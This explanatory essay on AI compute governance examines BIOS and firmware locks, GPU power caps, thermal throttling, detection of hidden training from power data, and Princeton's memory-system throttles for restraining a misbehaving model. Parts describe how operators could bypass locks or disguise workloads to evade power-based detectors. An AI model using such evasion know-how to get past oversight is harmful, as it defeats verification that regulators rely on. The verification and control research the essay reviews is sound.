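BIOS settings can determine whether some of a processor's safeguards are active. In 2024, while investigating crashes of desktop processors, Intel reported that many motherboards with its 600 and 700 series chipsets disabled thermal and power safeguards by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *intel issues statement about cpu crashes blames motherboard makers*. Intel's examples included limits on current, power and boosted clock speeds, but not the basic throttling at maximum temperature. In the same statement, carried by AnandTech's *In Light of Stability Concerns, Intel Issues Request to Motherboards Vendors*, Intel noted that most of the crash reports came from people whose boards allowed overclocking, which means running a chip faster than its rated speed.

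The board settings were only part of the explanation for the crashes. According to PC Gamer's *Intel clarifies what BIOS settings 13th/14th Gen CPUs should be used*, a bug later found in the microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, affected how some of the chips boosted their clock speeds.

Whatever their share of the blame, the board makers could turn the safeguards Intel had designed on or off in their firmware. Owners could lose these protections without doing anything, and many probably never knew. Intel responded by asking manufacturers to provide a default BIOS profile that matched its recommendations.

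### Settings on AI accelerators

On many NVIDIA GPUs, an administrator can set a target temperature for the GPU to maintain under load and a power cap in watts. Each must fall within the range that particular GPU supports. The administrator can also keep the clock rate within a chosen range. NVIDIA's manual lists the maximum operating temperature and the slowdown and shutdown temperatures only as values to read.

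Software can change the GPU's target temperature. This alters how warm the GPU runs in normal use but does not change the emergency thresholds. In an example listing that Rei, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum, received in reply to a question, the target was 83 °C, five degrees below the maximum operating temperature.

Another forum user, Parashar, tried to change one of those thresholds. Parashar's program could set a new power cap, but its repeated attempts to set a new slowdown temperature failed. Someone replied that only the "acoustic" kind of threshold, whose name suggests a link to fan noise, could be set this way. The general description in NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, a programming reference, does not mention this limit. It describes a function that sets a GPU's temperature thresholds and refers readers elsewhere for the types. One forum exchange does not establish that the limit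 applies to every GPU model, but it agrees with NVIDIA's manual.

An administrator can move the power cap in either direction, including above its default if the GPU's permitted maximum is higher. But the administrator's figure is not always the one that counts. In modules that combine a GPU with a CPU, NVIDIA enforces the lowest of several limits, and the administrator's cap is one of them:

*P*(enforced) = min(*P*(administrator), *P*(other limits))

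Suppose another limit caps the module at 700 watts. If the administrator requests a limit of 900, the cap stays at 700, but a request for 600 lowers it to 600.

NVIDIA has built a similar one-way control into its GPUs from the Rubin generation onward. An administrator can only lower the clock frequencies that the GPU uses at each voltage, within a range that depends on the GPU. As with Intel's temperature offset, the owner can only increase the chip's safety margin.

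According to NVIDIA, a power cap or clock range set in software returns to its default when the machine restarts or the driver unloads. A company that promised a regulator to run its GPUs at reduced power could set a cap this way, but any administrator could remove it, and someone would have to set it again after each restart.

NVIDIA restricts most of these changes to administrators, which stops an ordinary user of a shared cluster from slowing down everyone else's work. An administrator can give ordinary users access to some of the controls until the driver unloads. These restrictions don't constrain the cluster's owner, because the owner employs the administrator.

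Software can also make a chip hotter without changing any temperature setting. On GPUs with their own fans, an administrator can override the automatic control and set the fan speed manually, and NVIDIA warns that setting it too low can burn the GPU. The slowdown and shutdown thresholds stay in place, but the GPU then depends on them to limit heat that the fans would normally have removed.

### Below the operating system but within the owner's reach

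Protection that runs below the operating system can survive a crash or malicious software that has taken over the operating system, but it doesn't necessarily stop the owner from changing the limits. Firmware is software that manufacturers update to fix bugs, and on most PCs and servers the owner can open the BIOS settings before the operating system starts. If those settings include an option to relax a limit, the owner can use it without breaking into anything.

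Most servers can also be managed through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board with its own processor, firmware and network connection. Staff in another building can use it to check temperatures, control fans and restart the server, even when the operating system is not running. On many servers it can also cap power. Processors have interfaces for this kind of outside management. Intel describes one on the Series 3 as primarily for thermal, power and error management. NVIDIA lists a power-related setting for system administrators that its usual management software cannot change, so administrators presumably have to change it some other way.

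An inspector who examined only the operating system could miss changes made in the BIOS or through the management controller. The operating system's throttling records are also limited. Linux counts how often an Intel processor has throttled and for how long, and users can read these counters but not reset them, according to Pandruvada's *Intel thermal throttle events reporting*. But the counts restart each time the operating system boots, and because Linux maintains them itself, an owner who installed a modified version could make them show any value. The processor keeps a mark showing that it has throttled since the last reset, but software can clear it.

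Whether a value is read-only therefore depends on which software is writing to it. The operating system may be able to change a value that an application cannot, and the BIOS may be able to change one that the operating system cannot.

### Locks that last until a restart

Some processors let the BIOS lock settings before any other software can change them. Intel's 12th-generation Core processors have one lock that makes a group of temperature settings read-only and another for the power limits.

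The lock is useful because the BIOS runs before the operating system. The settings are unlocked when the processor comes out of a reset. The BIOS then chooses the values and locks them, so the processor ignores any attempt to change them once the operating system loads. A user named jk123, who wanted to tune a Xeon Gold 5420+ server processor, found the power limits already locked at start-up and asked on Intel's forum how to prevent it.

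It is not always clear which settings a lock covers. Replying to Korkmaz on the same forum, John McCalpin quoted Intel's manual, which describes locked power limits as "static and un-modifiable until next RESET". He found the wording ambiguous because it could apply to every setting in the group or only to the limits themselves. On Korkmaz's machine, some of the related switches could still be changed and others could not, so McCalpin suspected a further layer of control, probably in the BIOS. He added that public documentation of what the BIOS can configure is quite limited.

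These locks stop software that runs after the BIOS from changing the limits it set. They last until the computer restarts, when whoever controls the BIOS chooses the values again. Linux developers treat the locks as final. In *powercap*, a change to the Linux kernel, Syrjälä made a warning about BIOS-locked limits less prominent because "the user can't do anything about this", which is fair for a user working inside the operating system.

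How well a lock works thus depends on the threat. A lock set before the operating system starts would seriously hinder the kind of AI agent that Ma and Forzani worry about, provided the agent could not also alter the BIOS or reach the management controller. The company that owns the server could bypass the lock with little effort.

### What signed firmware adds

A manufacturer can narrow the owner's control over firmware by signing it. The manufacturer computes a short digital fingerprint of the code and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of that key, in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the machine starts, a small permanent program checks the signature before it lets the firmware run. If someone has changed even one byte of the code, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. Each piece of firmware can then check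 the next one in the same way. Intel lists Boot Guard, which checks the BIOS in this way, among the security features of the Series 3.

Signing and locking work best together. The signature check confirms that the firmware that sets a value came from whoever holds the key, and the lock keeps later software from changing that value. An owner who controls only the operating system cannot bypass either.

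But signed code may still not enforce a strict limit, because a valid signature shows only where the code came from and that nobody has altered it since. The motherboards in the 2024 dispute shipped with loosened defaults in their makers' own firmware, so a signature check using the board maker's key would have accepted that firmware. A signature also doesn't normally cover the settings an owner chooses in a BIOS menu, because these are stored as data, separately from the code. To restrict the owner's choices, the signed firmware itself would have to leave out the option or refuse values beyond a limit.

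Signed code can also contain mistakes. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in a new version, the old version still has a valid signature, and the chip will accept it unless the designers have also given it a way to reject outdated firmware. Researchers have shown that privileged software can misuse a processor's voltage controls to undermine its security, and vendors have responded by restricting access to those controls. Those restrictions arrived after the chips were in customers' hands. For a limit in a treaty, that would leave a period in which some owners could be exceeding it, and the fix would depend on those same owners installing an update. (Someone who can open the machine and interfere with its parts has further options, which no software lock addresses.)

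### Protecting an owner and binding one

In the Pentium 4 era, Intel could ship processors with throttling off at every reset and rely on BIOS writers to turn it on, because almost everyone involved wanted it on. Owners wanted their chips to last, and computer makers did not want machines returned for repair. Anyone who disabled throttling risked crashes and a shorter life for their own hardware, so Intel had little reason to stop a determined owner from turning it off.

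Even so, the protection was weakest where motherboard makers' interests diverged from Intel's. These companies compete partly on speed, which gave them a reason to relax limits on power and current, and many did. They were ordinary suppliers with no hostility toward Intel, and relaxing the limits could improve performance only modestly.

The owner of a cluster under a compute cap would have much more to gain. Removing the cap would give them more of the computation they bought the chips for, without overheating anything or shortening the chips' lives. The only downside would be the risk of getting caught. The cap would have to hold against someone who can restart the machine at will, controls its BIOS and management controller, and loses money every day the limit works.

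## Why a temperature limit does not cap training compute

A chip's thermal protection would not cap training compute, even if an inspector could guarantee that nobody would ever alter it. It responds to the chip's temperature, which depends on how much power the chip is drawing and how well it is cooled. A compute cap must instead limit the total computation done by all the chips in a training run over its full length.

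### The size of a training run

The total is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes 40%. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Slowing them down has these effects:

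| Number of chips | Speed of each chip | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Full | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Half | 58 days |
| 20,000 | Half | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1% | Nearly 8 years |

A developer whose chips run at half speed can reach the same total training compute by running them for twice as long or buying twice as many. At 1% of full speed, the training run would still be possible in principle, but nobody would start it.

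Parshall gives a formula for the longest run worth starting, which comes from the research group Epoch AI:

*T* = 1 / (*g*(hardware) + *g*(algorithms) + *g*(spending))

Each *g* is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. If a run would take longer than *T*, the developer does better to start later with better chips, better methods and more money. Parshall puts current growth at 1.37 times a year for hardware price-performance, 3 times for algorithms and 3.5 times for spending, which makes *T* about four and a half months. By that standard, the 10,000-chip run stops being worthwhile only if every chip stays below about a fifth of its full speed throughout.

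A treaty that slowed progress would lower this threshold. Under a strict international regime, Parshall expects much lower growth rates and a *T* of about two years. Developers would then have less reason to hurry, so the same run would be worth starting at anything above about 4% of full speed.

A purpose-built chip could hold itself at 1% of full speed indefinitely, but thermal throttling is much milder and ends when the chip cools. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports figures from earlier work on large clusters, where overheating GPUs, overloaded processors and congested networks can cut throughput by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. In those figures, the ordinary change in temperature over a day shifts throughput by only 1–2%. If heat halved the speed of an entire cluster for an hour every afternoon, its average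 speed would fall by about 2%, and a 29-day training run would finish about 15 hours late.

### One temperature, many speeds

The steady-state relation between temperature and power can be turned around to give the most power a chip can draw without exceeding its limit:

*P*(max) = (*T*(limit) − *T*(air)) / *R*

With a limit of 86 °C and air at 30 °C, the accelerator in the earlier example can draw its full 700 watts. With a poorer heat sink, whose thermal resistance *R* is 0.10 °C per watt instead of 0.08, it can draw only 560. If its voltage falls in proportion to its frequency, the chip then runs about 7% slower. Two owners with identical chips and temperature limits but different cooling can therefore get different amounts of work from them.

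If a regulator ordered a lower limit of 65 °C, the first chip could draw only about 440 watts and, on the same assumption, would lose about 15% of its speed. Its owner could restore the full 700 watts with a cooling system rated at 0.05 °C per watt, or with air 21 °C colder. Either change would comply with the rule and leave the chip unmodified. The limit would mostly penalise owners with hot machine rooms and small cooling budgets, who are unlikely to be training the largest models.

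Even when a heat limit reduces a chip's power, the effect on speed varies widely. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested power caps on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 with large matrix multiplications. Raising the cap improved performance substantially between 200 and 400 watts, but each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 added only about 10%. Lowering the cap from 700 watts to 500 would therefore reduce power by 29% but performance by only about 17%.

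Power can be cut to some extent without slowing some kinds of work. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation while they answered a single request that required long reasoning. They produced about 48 tokens (words or parts of words) a second with power capped at 600, 500 or 400 watts, because memory was the bottleneck. At 300 watts, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1. A regulator's cap between 300 and 400 watts might hardly restrict some programs and severely restrict others.

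Newer chips also do more work for the same heat. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, including the rest of the servers and the building's cooling. Air-cooled Blackwell chips with the same total computing speed would draw about 18 kilowatts, and the most efficient liquid-cooled ones about 15. A building that can power and cool the H100s could therefore reach about 1.7 times the computing speed after upgrading to the liquid-cooled chips. Any limit based on heat allows more computing with each generation of chips unless someone keeps lowering it.

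### How much work a joule pays for

A limit on power does not set a single limit on speed, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on an A100 for 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference. One joule was therefore enough for about 1.3 trillion operations at one extreme and 50 billion at the other.

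Most of the spread came from the number format, which changed the energy needed by a factor of 13.5. Multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes far less energy than multiplying 32-bit fractions. The lowest-energy case is artificial because it only multiplied zeros. But even within a single 16-bit format of a kind common in training, the energy varied by a factor of two.

Much of that remaining variation depends on the data, because some numbers make more of the circuitry switch than others. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test by Bhalachandra and colleagues, who ran the same large matrix multiplication on an A100 with fixed values and then with random ones. With random values, average power rose by 67% and speed fell by about 4%.

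Chips can also draw a lot of power while doing little computation. They draw some of it whenever they are on, so a GPU at 10% utilisation draws well over 10% of its peak power (*Energy Calculus*, 2026). For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained small language models on six types of GPU. Raising the batch size from 1 to 128 examples increased utilisation by a factor of 36 to 72, depending on the GPU, but power by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.0. On the A100, utilisation rose from 0.4% to 28.1% and power from 189 to 307 watts.

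Their main result is more encouraging for inferring work from power. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, as it usually is in large-scale training, power rose almost in a straight line with utilisation. They fitted a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size, and the typical error was about 1%. An operator who knows these details could get a good estimate, but a regulator would have to obtain them from the operator, who might have a reason to misstate them. Estimating work from temperature would also require knowing how the hardware was cooled.

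### What a temperature reading leaves out

A chip heats up in the same way whether it is training a language model, running a finished one for customers, or simulating the weather. Thermal protection applies equally to all three, as it should, because the chip is equally at risk in each case. But a temperature limit strict enough to obstruct AI training would also slow down chatbots and weather forecasts, which a rule aimed at large training runs does not need to restrict.

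The electrical signal does contain information about the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power each time the program updated the model's parameters, when memory speed limits the chip. A thermal limit does not use such patterns, because it acts only on whether a reading has crossed the set point.

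A chip's temperature also doesn't reflect its past work, so a chip that has trained for a month and then cooled down gives the same reading as a new one. Each chip responds only to the temperature of its own package or board, and nothing in the thermal system adds up the work of 10,000 chips, let alone chips in different buildings. The lack of a total matters more as developers learn to spread training out. In the method that Parshall describes, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and exchange updates only occasionally, so the groups don't have to share a site.

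A cap in joules would at least apply to total energy use, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest as one of the quantities a chip could meter. The A100 already has an internal counter of total energy, which Kimpson and colleagues used for their measurements. But the number of FLOP a given cap allowed would vary with the number format, the data and the chip.

### Slower training and weaker models

Slowing a chip's clock does not change the results of its arithmetic. A model trained for 58 days at half speed is as capable as the same model trained for 29 days at full speed. A speed limit reduces capability only if the delay or expense leads the developer to train a smaller model or none at all.

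A given amount of training compute also produces more capability over time as algorithms improve. At Parshall's current rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. That progress would make up for a halving of chip speed in less than eight months. Even at the 50% a year that Parshall assumes under a strict treaty, it would take only about twenty months.

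In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that any fixed threshold will go out of date. They want tamper-proof FLOP caps in chips, and suggest adjusting the caps using broad capability tests. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, the cap would come down. The idea is sensible, but they acknowledge that testing is still too imprecise to rely on without a large safety margin. Nobody could adjust a temperature limit this way, because no temperature corresponds to a level of capability.

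Fine-tuning and extra computation during inference also raise capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that running a widely used model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it. Throttling slows this work too, but it does not change the answers, and an operator who needs them sooner can often divide the work among more chips.

Slower training can still help a regulator. In the example, a developer whose chips run at half speed must either train for another month or add 10,000 chips, plus the buildings, power and networking they need. The many experiments that precede a large run would also take longer. If the compute behind frontier models doubles about every six months, as the estimates Ansari cites suggest, then permanently halving the speed of every chip would set developers back by about six months. That might be enough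 time to finish a safety test or a negotiation, and the higher cost could prevent some companies from doing the largest runs.

The delay that slower chips would cause developers is a reasonable argument for a speed limit, but a weak one for a thermal limit. It depends on a cut in speed that is deep, lasts for the whole training run and applies to every chip. Heat produces shallow, temporary cuts that affect some chips more than others, and better cooling removes them. Even a permanent halving of chip speed would delay developers only once, and compute would then grow as fast as before.

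### Power and heat as evidence

Power and heat may be more useful to an inspector as evidence than as a limit. Very large sites are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and that even publicly available satellite images show the transmission lines to industrial plants with comparable needs. Infrared images could also show the heat a building gives off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes such images mainly as a way to choose which sites to inspect.

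A warm building with a large power supply isn't necessarily an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, most likely an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and conclude that the size of the load does not show whether a site is used for AI. Smaller clusters are even harder to identify. Five thousand H100s need only about 6 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and many existing data centres could supply that.

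Parshall is more optimistic that inspectors could find small sites, provided they can use trustworthy records from the electricity grid. A group of 16 H100s draws as much power as about 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had the nearly constant demand that such a group would produce.

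There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

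Hidden chips are much harder to find when they share a meter with a large, legitimate customer, so Parshall relies on random inspections in those cases. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 16-chip sites would need about 130 sites, and roughly 235,000 places in the United States could conceal one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year, close to the roughly 30,000 that the federal workplace safety agency carries out. Both estimates depend on inspectors always finding the chips when they visit the right building, which seems optimistic.

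Finding the chips does not show what they are running. In April 2026, Ansari warned that power data alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study had measured how often a power-based detector would raise false alarms, which soon use up an inspectorate's time and goodwill.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power and temperature. Across nine GPU models, it was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of other work for training. It did much worse against the hardest disguised workloads. The readings also pass through software the operator controls, so the chip itself would have to protect them from tampering.

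In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training without the chip's own readings, by simulating a single meter on the power supply to an entire data centre. GPUs that train a model together exchange results at every step, which makes the site's power rise and fall about once a second. The detector checks five-minute stretches of power data for that rhythm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide.

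With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute stretch, an honest data centre would set off nearly three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such stretches. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive stretches, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for a whole run. Within a day, the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small-scale experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

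These false-alarm rates come from simulated data, and the researchers constructed the inference part of the simulation themselves. In a real data centre, some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of prompts, has a similar rhythm and could set off the detector. No one has yet published a false-alarm rate for a power meter at a working AI data centre.

A compute cap also requires an estimate of how much computation took place, and power data is weakest for this purpose. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who does the work it declares but also does secret work on the same chips. They ask how much secret work could go undetected if the inspector can only see the electricity bill and confirm the declared number format. They express this amount as a fraction of all the work the machine could have done in that format over the same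 period.

An operator could hide secret work equal to at least 0.41 of an A100's capacity while presenting a plausible bill, as real runs have demonstrated. The theoretical worst case is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the secret work may use a faster number format.

Further checks and assumptions reduce the upper figure to 0.059. For example, the inspector would have to rerun the declared work on trusted hardware and assume that the secret work resembles ordinary language-model calculations. The inspector would also need to know the clock rate at which the operator's chips ran, and no method of independently observing it is ready for use.

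## Throttles designed to reduce AI performance

A chip could also slow down on command, whatever its temperature. Ma and Forzani developed the most detailed published design for this with their Princeton University colleagues Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff. They want something milder than an off-switch. Shutting down a chip stops every other program on it, so an operator would hesitate to do it on the suspicion that an AI model was misbehaving. With a throttle, the operator could start with a small cut in speed and deepen it if the evidence of misbehavior grew stronger.

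The operator of a throttled model can wait longer for its output or switch to a smaller model that still runs quickly. Ma and Forzani count both as a loss of capability. In the first case, though, the throttle only reduces how many answers the model can produce per hour, which leaves more time for an investigation.

In an earlier paper, *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) examined US export rules that restrict a chip's total processing speed, bandwidth and performance density. By optimising chip designs within those rules, they made a language model read prompts 4% faster and generate text 27% faster than on a restricted baseline chip. They also showed how rules could define gaming chips whose architecture inherently limits AI performance. Limits like these last for the life of the chip, whereas Ma and Forzani's chip would run AI at full speed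 until someone triggered the throttle.

### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

The optimised designs probably helped generation more because a language model's two phases depend on different parts of the chip. In the first, prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

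In both phases, the chip mostly multiplies the model's parameters by numbers that represent the text. It has to fetch those parameters from the GPU's main memory. If each parameter takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, then

operations per byte fetched ≈ (2 × tokens processed together) / 2 = tokens processed together

Excluding attention, the step in which the model looks back over earlier text, processing a 4,000-token prompt therefore performs about 4,000 operations per byte, while generating a token for a single user performs only one. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Bole Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) puts the break-even point for NVIDIA's H200 at about 206 operations per byte. Above that point, arithmetic speed limits performance, while below it, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

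*AMMA* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a large model on an H100 used over 90% of the memory bandwidth and under 5% of the compute units during the attention step of generation for one request. Serving many users together narrows the gap, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token.

A GPU has smaller, faster stores of data between its main memory and its arithmetic units. All the cores share one of these, the L2 cache, which keeps recently used data. Each core also has its own workspace, called shared memory because the program's parallel threads on that core share it. During prompt reading, the cores repeatedly take the same data from the L2 cache. During generation, they reuse little of it, so the cache's size hardly matters, but they have to wait for almost all the data they need to arrive.

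### Four controls on the memory system

Ma and Forzani propose four controls, each with several levels:

- **Cache size.** The L2 cache sorts data into sets of 16 slots. The control stops new data from entering some of the slots.
- **Cache delay.** The chip holds each request to the L2 cache for a chosen number of clock cycles before answering it.
- **Cache bandwidth.** The L2 cache may send only one response every few cycles.
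- **Shared-memory access.** A core can normally reach 32 sections of its shared memory in the same cycle. The control reduces that number, to as few as four.

They tested these and other controls in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, which they configured to resemble an A100. The simulated GPU ran NVIDIA's optimised routines for matrix multiplication and attention, with dimensions taken from three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The deepest cuts left one eighth of the normal resource or made a delay eight times as long. For one representative matrix multiplication from each phase, they had these effects:

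| What the researchers cut | Loss of speed in prompt reading | Loss of speed in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay (lengthened) | 3% | 80% |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |
| Main-memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% |
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |
| L2 cache clock | 70% | 30% |
| Main-memory clock | 60% | 68% |

A smaller cache cuts the speed of prompt reading by 80%, making it take five times as long, because the cache can't hold all the data that the cores reuse and they have to fetch it from main memory repeatedly. A longer cache delay barely affects prompt reading because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait. They have much less to do during generation, so the delay adds directly to the running time.

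The cache-size control removes slots from each set and keeps the number of sets the same. Removing whole sets slowed prompt reading by 71%, but removing more sets could slow it less, because at some levels the data was spread very unevenly across the remaining sets. An operator therefore could not rely on removing sets to reach a particular speed.

The researchers also applied the controls in pairs, setting each to the level that halves the speed on its own. If two controls acted independently, the pair would leave a quarter of the normal speed. They scored each pair with

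score = log[(*P*(both) × *P*(normal)) / (*P*(first) × *P*(second))]

where *P* is the speed under each condition. Independent controls score zero. Most pairs scored below zero, because a program that is already waiting for one resource loses little when another becomes scarce. A few scored above it. For prompt reading, a smaller cache combined with slower main memory did more damage than the two separate results would predict, since the smaller cache sends more requests to the main memory.

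Real servers often mix the two phases, reading some users' prompts while generating answers for others. To see what happens in between, Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens in a matrix multiplication from 128 to 4,096. Cache delay had the most effect on small multiplications, and the other three controls had the most effect on large ones. The change occurred between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

They then estimated the effect on whole models by adding up the simulated times of the main operations in all three. The overall pattern was the same, but a longer cache delay slowed the attention step of generation much less than it slowed matrix multiplication. That hardly affected their totals, because attention took up only a small part of the time. But the texts in their generation tests averaged about 2,000 tokens, and attention takes longer as the text grows. An agent working through hundreds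 of thousands of tokens might lose much less than 80% of its speed to the same delay.

### Clock cuts

Thermal throttling mainly lowers the clock of the cores that do the arithmetic. Ma and Forzani left that clock unchanged and tested lower clocks in three parts of the memory system: the L2 cache, the main memory and the interconnect that carries data around the chip. Slowing the interconnect reduced prompt-reading speed more than any other control did, but the memory-system cuts usually slowed text generation substantially too.

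Ma and colleagues in Erlangen ran five language models, each with about 4 billion parameters, on an H200 at several core clock speeds, keeping its memory at full speed. Lowering the clock setting from 1,980 to 780 MHz, a cut of 61%, slowed the generation of 1,000-token outputs by about 1% or less in almost every case, and by 4% at most. Prompt reading, however, slowed down with the clock.

Generation became more sensitive to clock speed when the GPU produced long outputs for many requests at once. With 16 or more simultaneous requests and 16,000 output tokens, the two models with the most conventional form of attention needed a setting of 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full speed. In the 1,000-token tests, the software left the GPU idle between operations for more than half the time, so slower operations used up idle time instead of delaying the output. A more efficient server would have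 less idle time, so its GPU might be more sensitive to a slower clock.

Two other papers support the general pattern. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that the time per generated token levelled off as the clock rate rose, while prompt reading kept getting faster. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) found that raising the clock rate above about 400 MHz made no difference to generation time.

An overheating GPU could therefore halve its core clock and still generate answers for a few users at nearly its usual speed, although they would wait longer for the first word. Thermal throttling would be a poor way to restrain a model that is already producing output, whereas the Princeton design's cache delay acts directly on output generation.

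Ma and Forzani's objection that clock cuts are too indiscriminate is plausible, but they did not test it as thoroughly as the rest. Their published comparison with non-AI programs leaves out clock cuts. When they examined how much congestion each control causes elsewhere on the chip, they rated the interconnect and cache clocks as reasonable options for slowing prompt reading. They keep clock cuts as a coarse addition to the four controls. A manufacturer could build these cuts on the chip's existing circuits for frequency and voltage scaling.

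### Effects on non-AI programs

A selective throttle should not slow other work on the chip. Ma and Forzani tested this with six programs from NVIDIA's code samples, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. Deep cuts with the four controls generally slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language models. One exception was FDTD3d, which relies on shared memory, so restricting access to that memory slowed it too.

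For comparison, the researchers switched off some of the simulated GPU's cores, which slowed nearly every program, AI or not. Slowing particular circuits within the cores might be more selective, but the researchers rejected this option because a manufacturer would have to redesign the cores.

The shared-memory control could throttle some cores and leave the rest at full speed, because each core has its own shared memory. It also causes almost no extra congestion in the rest of the memory system. On a GPU that several customers share, an operator might be able to slow one customer's model without disturbing the others.

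Six sample programs at their default settings are a small test. The controls respond to how a program uses memory, regardless of its purpose. A physics simulation that spends its time multiplying large matrices would probably slow down about as much as prompt reading, while an AI model with a different pattern of memory use might slow down less. The controls are "selective" only between patterns of memory use, which in these tests happened to match the line between language models and other software fairly well.

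Proposals for licensing chips include a similar idea. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out, a chip without a valid licence could lose only one capability, such as memory transfers. The Princeton results would help a designer choose which capability to restrict, at least for language models.

### Hardware cost and settling time

Ma and Forzani measure the cost of their controls in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The simulated A100 divides its L2 cache into 40 banks, and each bank needs its own copy of the added circuits:

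- Cache size: 16 slots × 8 levels × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops
- Cache delay: (11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680
- Cache bandwidth: (3 + 1 + 256) × 40 = 10,400

In the last two, the 256 bits hold a request or response while it waits, and most of the remaining bits count cycles. The shared-memory control needs no extra flip-flops, only some logic. All four together would need about 26,000, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. That count excludes whatever a manufacturer would add to receive and verify a command. The circuits are variations on familiar ones. For example, some Intel processors already restrict which cache slots a program can use, to stop one program from crowding out another.

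Each control changes level within a single clock cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. The researchers made cuts partway through a prompt-reading multiplication and measured how fast the simulated GPU executed instructions. After the deepest cut in shared-memory access, the speed settled within about 5,000 cycles and then stayed within 15% of its new level. After cuts in cache bandwidth, it settled in 5,000 to 7,000 cycles. After the deepest cut in cache size, it took about 80,000 cycles to settle and fluctuated more afterwards. Settling took longer because data already in the blocked slots remains usable until the program moves on to other data.

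At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds (80,000 ÷ 1.41 billion). The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times too long. The shorter delay is better for the design. A model generating 48 tokens a second, like the one in the earlier Blackwell example, takes about 21 milliseconds per token, so even the slowest of these cuts would take full effect well within that time.

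Cache delay during generation has no comparable settling time. After the cut, the simulated GPU kept issuing instructions at a similar rate, and the lost time appeared as a long tail at the end of the calculation. The total slowdown was still consistent with the earlier result.

### Simulated results and untested training

All the slowdowns in the Princeton study come from simulation. The researchers used a real A100 only to measure how heavily different matrix multiplications load its components, so they could choose representative multiplications.

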